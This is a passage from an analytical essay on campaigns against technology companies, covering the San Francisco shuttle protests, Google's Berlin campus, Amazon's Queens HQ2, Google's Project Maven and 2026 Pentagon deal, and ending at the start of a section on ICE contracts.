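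The hub study also showed that the city had little control over the shuttles. California licenses private shuttles, so San Francisco couldn't make them join its program. If the rules became too burdensome, companies could give up their permits and go back to finding their own curb space. The transit agency's board voted in February 2017 to continue the existing program.

By then the opponents had lost in court too. They had sued over the pilot in May 2014, and Google, Apple and Genentech had joined the case on the city's side. In April 2016 a judge dismissed the suit as moot because the pilot was over. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Dismissing legal challenge to SFMTA's pilot bus shuttle program as moot* (2016) reports that the judge would also have rejected the argument that state law barred the program.

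### Money and streets

The fees raised far less than the billion dollars the protesters wanted, which would have been $500 million a year. At 2,978 stops a day, $3.67 a stop (the rate from July 2015) and 22 working days a month, the program would bring in about $2.9 million a year, or about 64 cents each time a passenger got on or off. After the fee rose to $7.31 in 2016, the city collected $2.1 million in six months, an annual rate of $4.2 million. All of the fee income went on running the program, including the officers who policed it, with none left for housing or eviction defense.

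Separately, in February 2014, Google gave the city $6.8 million to keep Muni free for low-income young people for two more years. That was $3.4 million a year, more than the shuttle fees would raise from all companies combined in 2015. According to a transit agency (SFMTA) paper, the program's future would have been uncertain without the money. In the San Francisco Mayor's Office announcement, *Mayor Lee, Supervisors & SFMTA Announce $6.8 Million Gift from Google*, Campos said he was glad that the people of San Francisco "have been heard". Another supervisor, David Chiu, said he had been urging technology companies, publicly and privately, to do more for the city.

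The gift is the best candidate for a concession that the blockades helped bring about. It came less than three months after the first blockade, while Google was under constant criticism, and public transit was on Heart of the City's list of things the industry should fund. But Google chose the amount and the cause, and it took on no continuing obligation. Free transit outlasted the gift, and the city later used $2 million from its own budget to extend it to everyone aged 18 and under (San Francisco Mayor's Office, *Mayor London Breed and Supervisor Myrna Melgar Announce Expansion of Free Muni*).

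The protesters also won part of their demand about residential neighborhoods. From April 2016 the city confined shuttles longer than 35 feet to main roads. The monthly number of shuttles on small residential streets fell from 3,696 that April to 334 in August. Ordinary complaints probably did more than the blockades to bring about the restriction. During the pilot the transit agency logged 296 complaints, mostly about shuttles stopping or driving where people didn't want them, including 69 from a single resident of the Noe Valley neighborhood.

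The permit program was still running in 2026. SFMTA's *Commuter Shuttle Program FAQs* gives a fee of $9.35 per stop and lists 12 shuttle providers and 99 zones, below the limit of 125 zones. If shuttles stopped as often as in October 2021, the latest count it gives, the fee would raise about $3.7 million a year. SFMTA's *2026-2027 Commuter Shuttle Permit Terms and Conditions* now requires companies to have contingency plans for rallies and protests that block their routes.

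*Tech buses were once ubiquitous on SF streets*, a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle report in Mass Transit, found that shuttles were making 40 percent fewer stops a month than in 2019. Remote work, which spread during the pandemic, caused the drop and took more shuttles off the city's streets than the protests did.

### Attention as the gain

Dreyer accepts that the campaign lost at City Hall but does not consider it a failure. "Successes may not come in the form of policy change," the organizer writes, pointing instead to a growing movement and the reporting that followed. By Dreyer's count, more than a hundred media outlets covered the first blockade. When reporters came to cover the buses, tenants' groups could introduce them to people who were losing their homes.

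The costumes, the mock ticket and the staged argument suggest that the organizers wanted coverage from the beginning and didn't just claim so after the defeat. McElroy's two events make a useful comparison, because many of the same activists protested over the same issue three months apart, and only the blockade drew a crowd of reporters. But the activists demanded a halt to evictions and money for housing, and Dreyer doesn't name any housing measure that the coverage helped to pass.

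The coverage also had drawbacks. McElroy recalls a journalist who refused to interview a Filipina family facing eviction and asked for white tenants instead. Reporters called the campaign "anti-tech", a label the organizers rejected, and judged how well it was doing by the size of its blockades. In 2015, after teachers at an elementary school lost parking spaces to a bus stop, about a dozen people stopped a Google bus at short notice. A few days later the San Francisco Chronicle ran an article on whether the anti-tech movement was obsolete.

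## Google's Berlin campus and Amazon's Queens headquarters, 2016–2019

Residents of Berlin and New York feared the same rise in rents as San Francisco's shuttle protesters, but they were trying to stop a technology company from moving in, not fighting an industry that was already there. Google gave up a planned start-up center in Berlin in October 2018 after two years of protest, and Amazon gave up a planned headquarters in Queens in February 2019 after three months.

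### A substation in Kreuzberg

In November 2016 Google announced that it would open a "Campus" in the Umspannwerk, a former electrical substation in Kreuzberg, a Berlin district long known for its squats and radical politics. Google planned 3,000 square meters of offices, a café and shared workspace, according to Rousseau's *Berlin's punk-rock district charges into battle against Google* (2018). It already ran Campuses in six other cities, where it advised people starting companies.

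Dobush's *Google Had Plans for a Trendy Campus in Berlin* (2018) cites a 71 percent rise in Kreuzberg property prices in 2017. Shopkeepers were especially exposed to rent increases because the law limited residential rents but not commercial ones. The owner of a record store across the street from the planned campus, whose rent had almost doubled in 14 years, told The Local (*How a grassroots group in Berlin took on Google*) that the campus would have pushed rents up further. Other opponents cared more about mass surveillance and tax evasion, and set up a website called "F*** Off Google" that also covered those subjects.

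The campaign had no single leadership. Neighborhood groups formed an alliance under the slogan "Google is not a good neighbor", while anarchists ran an "Anti-Google Café" and distributed a newspaper with a print run of 8,000. From early 2018, posters advertised noise protests, not registered with the police, outside the building on the first Friday of every month. Vandals repeatedly spray-painted the substation. *Breaking Google Campus* (2019), an anonymous participant's account on The Anarchist Library, admits that few neighbors joined the noise protests and that turnout at the registered demonstrations was low for Berlin.

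On 7 September 2018 activists occupied the construction site. Their statement, which Paul (2018) circulated on a mailing list, demanded that Google "immediately and irrevocably" withdraw from the building and invited neighbors to an assembly there at six that evening. The occupation ended before four. According to the participant's account, it was the only action that stopped work on the site, and it did so only briefly.

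On 24 October Google announced that it would hand the space to two Berlin organizations: Karuna, which helps children and young people in need, and betterplace, an online donation platform. Google would pay for the renovation and upkeep, which Dobush puts at €14.5 million. It kept its corporate office in Berlin but said it had no plans for another Campus in the city.

### Did protest drive Google out?

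Google's spokesman, Ralf Bremer, denied that protests had made the company abandon its Berlin campus. "We don't allow ourselves to be dictated to by protests," he told the Berliner Zeitung. In DW's *Google leaves Berlin campus after demos* (2018), he said the company had realized within months that the building should serve charities as well as start-ups, and had eventually decided to give charities the whole building. He described the protesters as a small, loud group that had refused to talk. The campaigners claimed victory. One of them, who used the alias Larry Pageblank, pointed out that Google had met no protest in the six cities where it did open a Campus.

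Bremer would probably have issued that denial whatever the reason for the decision, so Carolin Silbernagl of betterplace is a more useful witness. She told DW that Google had been talking to the two organizations from an early stage, after noticing that it might not have done enough to engage with the local area. Betterplace advised Google to consider social projects, which rising rents were also pushing out, but the offer of the whole building still came as a surprise. Silbernagl had reason to be kind to Google, which was paying for the space, yet even by her account local discontent started the rethink. Since the talks began early, the September occupation probably did not decide the matter by itself.

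Google was not saving money either, since it kept paying for the building. The anonymous participant thinks the protests worked by damaging Google's image, because security guards at the door do not suit a company that wants to look open and friendly. That is plausible, especially for a center meant to attract local entrepreneurs. The campaigners had no veto point, and Berlin's mayor had welcomed the Campus. But Google's concession cost, in Luders's terms, was low. A start-up center was a tiny part of its business, so persistent embarrassment may have been enough to make it concede.

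The occupiers' flyers demanded that there be no Campus and that the neighborhood get a space where it could meet. They won the first demand completely and the second in part. Social projects could use the building at well below market rents, but Google had chosen who would run it. Google also remained the leaseholder, although the occupiers had told it to leave altogether. *Umspannwerk Kreuzberg, 2019*, a page by the project's architects, AUKETT + HEESE, lists the conversion for nonprofit organizations as completed, so Google kept its promise at least that far. According to the participant's account, the arrangement was for five years and amounted to whitewashing.

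Google continued its other work in Berlin, including its start-up program, and opened a new office in the central district of Mitte. Kreuzberg's shopkeepers could still count the result as a win, but it meant much less to people who objected to Google's business model. Sebastian Czaja, who led the pro-business Free Democrats in Berlin, called the handover a "sugarcoated capitulation" and warned that it would encourage people to block any change.

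### What New York offered Amazon

Amazon's project was far larger. In September 2017 the company invited cities to compete for a second headquarters, HQ2, with 50,000 jobs. On 13 November 2018 it announced that it would split the project between Arlington, Virginia, and Long Island City, a former industrial area of Queens. *Lessons from New York City's Struggle Against Amazon HQ2* (Lang and Stabrowski, 2020) describes the Queens plan as 4 to 8 million square feet of offices and 25,000 jobs over ten years, at an average salary of $150,000.

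In return, the state and city offered incentives, which officials itemized in remarks published by the City of New York:

| Incentive | Offered by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Excelsior tax credits, tied to job creation | State | $1.2 billion |
| Capital grant for construction | State | $505 million |
| REAP tax credits, tied to relocated jobs | City | $897 million |
| ICAP property tax relief | City | $386 million |
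| Total | | $2.99 billion |

That comes to about $120,000 per job, mostly in tax breaks rather than government payments.

Opposition began before Amazon chose a site. In October 2017 a coalition of unions and community groups wrote to the mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the governor, Andrew Cuomo, opposing any subsidy for the company. According to The Nation's *The Amazon Deal Was Not Brought Down by a Handful of Politicians*, which is sympathetic to the organizers, opponents rallied in Long Island City the day after Amazon announced its choice, and later that month 150 people occupied an Amazon store in Manhattan for an hour on one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Some opponents wanted better terms or a more open process. Others opposed any deal, because they believed the headquarters would drive up rents or because Amazon supplied technology to immigration authorities.

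The occupation was direct action, but it did Amazon very little harm. Jimmy Van Bramer, the city council member for the area, thought the company felt the most pressure at two council hearings, in December and January. Council members questioned its executives for hours while protesters chanted and unfurled banners. At the second hearing an Amazon executive, Brian Huseman, said the company would not stay neutral if its New York workers tried to unionize. Stuart Appelbaum, president of the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union (RWDSU), called this the turning point.

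### A divided working class

Unions were split over the Amazon deal. James DeFilippis, a Rutgers urban planning professor who studied the working-class organizations involved, explains why in EJB Talks' *Economic development, immigration and urban planning* (2021). The Teamsters and the RWDSU opposed the deal because they objected to conditions in Amazon's warehouses and delivery operations. The construction unions supported it because they had been promised the building work, and the union for janitors and security guards had its own agreement with Amazon. Unions for health workers and teachers also backed it. DeFilippis thinks the health workers' union did so because it depended on Cuomo for Medicaid payment rates.

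Community organizations were similarly divided. Groups that organized immigrants and tenants tended to oppose the headquarters, while nonprofits that stood to receive job-training money supported it. Tenants did not all agree either. According to The Century Foundation, April Simpson, president of the tenants' association at Queensbridge Houses, the large public housing project near the site, was open to Amazon's arrival.

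DeFilippis argues that each organization followed its own institutional interests. This is more convincing than treating either side as speaking for working-class Queens, but it makes the outcome harder to explain, because a company with divided opponents would normally expect to win.

Most New York City voters also supported the headquarters. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in Gillespie's *Around 60% of New Yorkers Approve of Amazon Opening a Headquarters* (2018), 57 percent approved and 26 percent were opposed. Approval was slightly higher in Queens, at 60 percent. Voters were more divided on the incentives, with 46 percent in favor and 44 percent against.

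Opponents who canvassed Queens in February 2019 said at least 400 of the 500 people they spoke to did not want Amazon. But they were collecting signatures, which is a poor way to sample opinion. The Intercept's *Amazon Pullout Shows What Anti-Capitalist Organizing and Leftist Politicians Can Do* objects that the polls presented the project only as a source of jobs. Better wording might have lowered support, but it probably would not have made opponents the majority, since a later poll that mentioned incentives of up to $3 billion still found twice as many supporters as opponents.

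### The seat on the state board

Opponents' best chance of stopping Amazon's Queens headquarters was at the Public Authorities Control Board, a little-known state body that had to approve part of the financing. Any one of its three voting members could veto the plan (Wang and McKinley, *Amazon Wants to Come to New York*). On 4 February 2019 the leader of the State Senate's new Democratic majority nominated Michael Gianaris to the board. He represented Long Island City and was one of the deal's fiercest critics.

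Gianaris never joined the board because Cuomo did not confirm his nomination, and the Senate leader withdrew it after Amazon pulled out. According to WNYC's *Amazon Opponent Passed Over for State Board* (2019), Cuomo's budget director, Robert Mujica, said the governor had told Amazon directly that he would never accept an opponent of the project. The board would have voted on the construction grant, about a sixth of the incentives.

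However, the prospect of a veto was enough to make Amazon withdraw. Reuters' *How Amazon scrapped its plans for a New York headquarters* (2019), citing two people briefed on the company's internal talks, reports that within days of the nomination executives were weighing whether to continue. They worried about waiting more than a year for the board's vote, which was not due until 2020. Amazon had signed no binding contracts for the land and could put the jobs in its other offices, so it had little to lose by leaving.

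On 14 February Amazon announced that it was withdrawing. In a statement quoted in Morris's *Amazon Cancels New York Headquarters Plans* (2019), the company said that 70 percent of New Yorkers supported the project but that "a number of state and local politicians" opposed it and would not work with the company. Gianaris compared Amazon to a petulant child who takes the ball and leaves.

DeFilippis offers another reason for Amazon's withdrawal. The day before it, Appelbaum and other labor leaders had met Cuomo and four Amazon officials, and Appelbaum thought the meeting had gone well. DeFilippis argues that any agreement with the unions about warehouses in New York would have led workers elsewhere to ask for the same, which could have cost Amazon more than $3 billion. Polaroid's founder had worried about the same kind of precedent. DeFilippis is inferring Amazon's motive, while Reuters had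 sources close to the talks. The two accounts are compatible, though, because a year of waiting would have given the unions a year to press for concessions.

### Organizers or politicians?

Amazon blamed politicians, while many organizers thought they deserved the credit themselves. Van Bramer agreed with the organizers, saying that grassroots pressure had given elected opponents "fuel and backup". Politicians have reason to flatter the groups that campaign for them, so Mujica's account is better evidence because he was against the campaign. In an open letter quoted in FEE's *New York State Budget Director on the "Fundamental Ignorance"* (2019), he complained that the Queens politicians who opposed Amazon had been for the move to Long Island City "before Twitter convinced them to be against it", and had signed a letter supporting it.

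Mujica also accused the RWDSU of paying community groups to oppose the deal as a bargaining tactic. He worked for Cuomo and had reason to blame someone else, but his account supports the organizers' main point that pressure from outside government changed politicians' positions. The 2018 elections also mattered because they brought in several left-wing Democrats and gave Gianaris's party the power to nominate him. Lang and Stabrowski caution that the true reasons for Amazon's decision may never be known, but the company, the organizers and the governor's office, which disagreed about almost everything else, all attributed it to local opposition.

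The protesters therefore seem to have won indirectly. They helped turn officials against the project, and one of those officials nearly got a seat from which he could block it. Amazon's disruption cost came far more from the resulting delay and uncertainty than from an hour's lost sales at a store.

### What New York gave up

Cuomo called the loss the "greatest tragedy" he had seen in politics, according to City & State's *Cuomo clashes with Stewart-Cousins over HQ2* (2019). Business and labor leaders asked Amazon to reconsider in the Partnership for New York City's *Open Letter to Amazon Chief Executive Jeff Bezos* (2019), citing 25,000 permanent jobs, 11,000 union construction and maintenance jobs and $28 billion in tax revenue. In Siena College's statewide poll, *2/3 of Voters Say Amazon Cancelling Queens HQ Bad for NY* (2019), 67 percent of voters called the cancellation bad for New York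 and 21 percent disagreed.

Opponents replied that Amazon would keep growing in New York without the incentives. They seemed right that December, when the company leased 335,000 square feet near Hudson Yards in Manhattan for more than 1,500 employees. Amazon received no incentives for the lease, according to AP's *New Amazon lease for NY space renews debate over failed deal* (2019). Gianaris (2019) said "We dodged a $3 billion bullet" in *Statement From Senate Deputy Leader Gianaris On Amazon's Decision*.

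Judging that reply means treating the subsidy, the jobs and the neighborhood separately.

Most of the $3 billion subsidy was not freed for other uses when Amazon withdrew, although Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another prominent opponent, suggested that New York could now spend it on teachers and subways. Only the $505 million grant would have been available for something else, because tax credits for jobs that are never created leave no money to spend. The rest is a saving only to the extent that Amazon, or another employer in its place, came anyway and paid full taxes.

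Officials expected the project to bring in as much as $27.5 billion in revenue over 25 years, or about $24.5 billion after the incentives. On those figures, the cancellation left public finances better off only if at least 89 percent of the revenue would have arrived without the deal. That is a large share, although the projection came from people promoting the project. Other technology companies did expand in the city. Bloomberg reports that Facebook leased more than 1.5 million square feet there a few weeks before Amazon's Hudson Yards lease. Some of the people Amazon would have hired presumably found work at these other companies.

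The Hudson Yards lease accounted for about 6 percent of the jobs planned for the canceled campus and at most 8 percent of the space. Amazon kept expanding in Manhattan afterward. In 2020 it bought the former Lord & Taylor department store on Fifth Avenue, and more than 2,000 employees later moved in, according to Amazon. In 2025 it bought another Fifth Avenue building and signed one of the year's largest office leases in Manhattan. CoStar News' *These two Manhattan office buildings are set to bear the brunt* (2025) reports these deals alongside Amazon's plans to cut 660 jobs in the city.

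Amazon employed more than 47,000 people in New York State by then, but that total is a poor measure of the jobs that replaced HQ2. The company would not give CoStar News a figure for the city, and the statewide total includes warehouse workers, whose jobs are very different from office jobs paying $150,000. Amazon was also growing in Manhattan before the Queens deal. Gothamist (2017) describes a 359,000-square-foot office for which the state had offered up to $20 million in tax credits. Some of the later growth would therefore probably have happened even with HQ2, and can't be counted as replacing it.

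New York probably lost a large share of the 25,000 jobs, though nobody can say how large. Many of them moved elsewhere in the country, because Amazon planned to spread the hiring across its other offices. The loss was also modest for a city of New York's size. *The Inside Story of Amazon HQ2* (Young, Moran and Braun, 2019) put the city's employment at 4.6 million and its job growth in 2018 at 71,000, while Amazon's promise averaged 2,500 jobs a year. The construction and maintenance workers who had been counting on the project had a more immediate reason to complain.

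Amazon's withdrawal kept a campus for 25,000 well-paid workers out of Long Island City, as many residents had asked, but it did not prevent gentrification. City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, counts about 26,600 homes completed or approved there since the early 2000s and describes the area as a boomtown even after Amazon withdrew. Rents near the site might well have risen faster with the headquarters, but housing demand was already strong without it.

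Some of the opponents then formed a community land trust, a nonprofit that holds land for local use. As an alternative to the headquarters, they proposed filling a large city-owned building on the Amazon site with workshops, artists' studios and a food co-op. De Laurentis and DeFilippis report in *From Amazon to Community-Controlled Economic Development* that the trust had support from local politicians and money for its first employee but did not yet own the building. Both belong to the trust, so they are not neutral about its prospects.

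The RWDSU wanted Amazon to promise to stay neutral on unions, but Amazon left without doing so, and the union lost the leverage that the headquarters had given it. Opponents of subsidies stopped Amazon's, but state legislators later renewed both of the city tax breaks that the company would have used, according to The CITY's *Google Won't Take Office Building Tax Breaks That Amazon Searched For*. DeFilippis adds that even Amazon's Hudson Yards offices benefited from public money, because the development had been subsidized before Amazon signed its lease.

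## Google's Project Maven contract, 2018–2026

Less than five months before it abandoned its Berlin campus, Google also gave in to opposition from its own employees. On 1 June 2018, managers told staff that the company would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. For almost seven years after that, Google kept a public promise not to build AI weapons. In April 2026, however, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI models on classified networks, on the same day that hundreds of employees asked it not to.

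### A small contract with large prospects

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to help analysts interpret video from its 1,100 drones and choose targets for air strikes on the Islamic State, according to The Intercept. Google supplied computer vision software to detect and identify objects in the images. Google said that the work used low-resolution video and that "saving lives was the overarching intent". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) warned that the work could help lead to fully autonomous drone strikes. Both could be right, because software that identifies a vehicle can help an operator avoid hitting it as well as target it.

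Google quietly won the Maven work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. After the news came out, executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept revealed that the company expected the business to grow to $250 million a year. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) cites a defense official who called Maven a "pathfinder" project that could lead to more Pentagon work for Google.

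### Three months of protest

Gizmodo and The Intercept disclosed the contract in March 2018. By mid-April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's part in Maven. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war," and the number of signatures later reached about 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 1,000 academics eventually signed a separate letter calling on Google to terminate the contract and commit to not developing military technology.

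This was a contract campaign, like the one at Polaroid, and most of it was petitioning. The resignations came closest to direct action because they took away labor that Google needed. A dozen resignations is very few for a company of Google's size, but experienced AI researchers were hard to replace, and the academics' letter suggested that future recruits might object too.

Managers first tried a smaller concession. At a staff meeting in April, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, apologized that the company had signed the Maven contract without ethical guidelines and promised that it would take on no more such work until it had some. Meyer reports that some employees left the meeting still worried that Google was pursuing JEDI, a big Pentagon cloud contract. About seven weeks later, Greene announced that Google would not renew Maven but would keep working on it until the 18-month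 contract ended in March 2019.

Google did not publicly credit the protesters for its decision not to seek more Maven work. It acknowledged calls to cancel the contract but said that it "honors its contracts". It attributed the decision to its new AI principles, and said it had seen the need for such principles when it first considered the contract. If so, managers signed the contract knowing that the principles were missing, which Greene had apologized for.

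The employees' protests almost certainly caused the decision. Managers had been expecting $250 million a year from this work, and they gave it up about three months after the press disclosed the work. Some Pentagon officials, who had no reason to flatter the protesters, also blamed the protests. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in response to employees' protests (quoted in Alex Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026).

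Google also gave up fairly little by yielding. The contract had an end date, so Google could keep its word to the Pentagon and satisfy most of its critics by letting the contract expire. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was mainly future business, while the disruption cost was the loss of researchers whom Google badly wanted to keep.

### The weapons pledge

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. In them, Google promised not to build weapons, or anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (Data Center Dynamics, *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*). It also ruled out surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge.

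The pledge was worded so loosely that it arguably did not forbid even Maven, the project that had provoked it, because Maven's software was for identifying objects. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, productivity tools and health care. It later won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. It also sold cloud services to the Israeli government, and fired employees who held sit-ins over that deal in 2024.

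Still, the principles did restrain Google. Alex Turner credits them with its decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018. By staying out of Maven, Google may also have given up as much as $1.5 billion between March 2019, when the contract ended, and February 2025, when it withdrew the pledge. That estimate is based on the company's own forecast of $250 million a year.

### Maven without Google

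The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over Google's work (Tom's Hardware, *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 more than 100,000 military personnel were using the system (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It had replaced six to ten other data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Tom's Hardware puts the program's size at $13 billion.

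Google left Maven, as the employees' letter had asked. But other companies took over the work, so Google's departure did little to slow the military's use of AI in choosing targets. Polaroid's withdrawal from South Africa had similarly little effect on the country's passbook system.

### The pledge disappears

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

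The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google could end it without anyone's permission because it was a statement of company policy, published on Google's website, and the employees who had won it had no contract they could enforce.

Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner objected that Google now seemed to ask only whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms, and that nobody can violate a principle of deciding case by case.

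Google still showed some restraint after the pledge ended. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware reports that internal records showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

### "Any lawful purpose"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to remove the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its existing contract. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defense contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the new terms.

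Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to keep Google from doing the same. He thought the company's executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes, and would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But he thought they might listen to a few people they could not replace, or even to one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

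Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to act, and had lunch with Dean in March. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the New York Times reported that the Google signatures on it added to Pentagon officials' doubts about the company. But Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis referred them to two senior policy staff, who had not given Turner an assessment by the time Google signed.

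On Monday 27 April, employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military work. More than 600 had signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Google signed the agreement at four o'clock that day, Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports. A week later the letter had about 1,000 signatures.

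The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a line that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts consider that line unenforceable. Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full discretion over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

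Such terms also weaken the internal review that stopped the drone-swarm project. Reviewers could object to that project because they knew its purpose, but Google will usually not know how the military uses Gemini on a classified network.

### Why the second revolt failed

The two letters reached Pichai in very different circumstances:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600, later 1,000 |
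| Timing | Seven months after Google won the contract | The day Google signed |
| Money | $9 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | Amendment to a $200 million contract |
| What yielding required | Letting a contract expire | Refusing terms the Pentagon wanted from all its AI contractors |

Some former employees blame the job market. Workers who expect to struggle to find another job have good reason not to sign a protest letter. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might even replace engineers. The same article, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), cites a DeepMind researcher who thinks shrinking headcounts have made internal protest harder.

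This explains the shorter list of names better than it explains Google's decision. Managers signed the agreement on the day the letter arrived, without waiting to see how many more people would join. The most sought-after researchers still had bargaining power, though few of them used it. OpenAI's safety team approached Turner after he left, and Pichai tried to keep Dean when he decided to go.

Restrictions on internal communication probably mattered more. Laura Nolan says Google shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven revolt. Google never announced the 2026 agreement to staff, and the DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about it in early May. Turner found supporters by noting who had put hearts on his messages in a discussion channel, then contacting them privately. He still got 250 signatures very quickly, so organizing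 remained possible, at least within Google's research divisions. But a campaign that has to recruit in private will struggle to reach thousands of people before a deal is done.

Google could also point to rivals that had already signed. On 1 May the Pentagon named it as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). That would have made it hard for critics to single Google out. Willing competitors were not new, since Palantir had been able to replace Google on Maven. The bigger change was that refusing would now have put Google in a conspicuous minority with Anthropic, much as the chain stores in Austin had feared being the only ones to desegregate.

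Anthropic's treatment showed how much a company could lose by refusing the Pentagon. A federal judge called the supply-chain risk label "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, but the Pentagon continued to replace the company's models. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials expected in September to finish moving all classified AI work off the models by October. Google had other government contracts to protect and, as Turner warned in an internal memo, was exposed to antitrust action. Conceding would therefore have cost Google far more than the $200 million contract.

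Government pressure is the best single explanation for why Google would not back down in April 2026, but it cannot be the only one. Google had removed its weapons pledge 11 months before the Pentagon set its deadline. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Gemini, and its daily users grew from 80,000 to 1.5 million within six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Google's leaders evidently wanted military business before anyone threatened them. OpenAI faced the same deadline and seems to have obtained tighter terms, although it had published less of its contract, and other clauses may weaken those terms.

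The first revolt affected the second in ways its organizers could not have planned. Google responded by making internal organizing harder, but the revolt also left Pentagon officials afraid that Google would back out again, which made the company a less attractive supplier eight years later.

### Resignations and a union vote

Dean left Google in August 2026. Alex Turner thinks Dean's departure honored his 2018 pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon agreement. Beatrice Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) describes other problems at DeepMind at the time. Whatever his reason, Dean left after the deal, when threatening to resign could no longer prevent it, so Turner's idea that one irreplaceable person could stop such a contract remains untested.

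Others did say they were leaving over military work. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*). Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, followed in October. Before resigning, Liguori had tried refusing to work. The day after news of the agreement broke, she began using sick leave and vacation days for what *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls a personal sick-out. She was one engineer and had been working on electricity grids, so her absence could not hold up Gemini.

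These departures were spread over several months, whereas those of 2018 came in a single spring. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could fill the empty positions, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori said that her employment contract barred her from criticizing Google for life. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

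The most serious attempt to rebuild workers' bargaining power is the union drive that DeepMind employees in London began in May 2026. It would create the first union at a frontier AI developer, according to Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). After talks with Google about voluntary recognition failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would be binding on Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

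By 1 December staff were expecting to vote soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people and wants them to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Polaroid's workers had no such right when the company fired them, and Google's principles never gave employees one. Google would also find a union agreement harder to abandon than a pledge on its website. But a right to refuse would not by itself stop a military contract, because Google could assign the work to people willing to do it, including employees outside Britain.

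## Contracts with US immigration enforcement, 2018–2026

In June 2018, the month Google agreed to let its Project Maven contract expire, Amazon employees asked their company to cut ties with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests, detains and deports immigrants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon employees demand company cut ties with ICE* (2018) linked their demand to employee campaigns at Google and Microsoft. The first Trump administration was separating thousands of migrant children from their families, and activists soon made the same demand of technology companies of every size. Of Amazon, Palantir, GitHub and Chef, only Chef, a small Seattle software firm, agreed.

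### What the agencies bought

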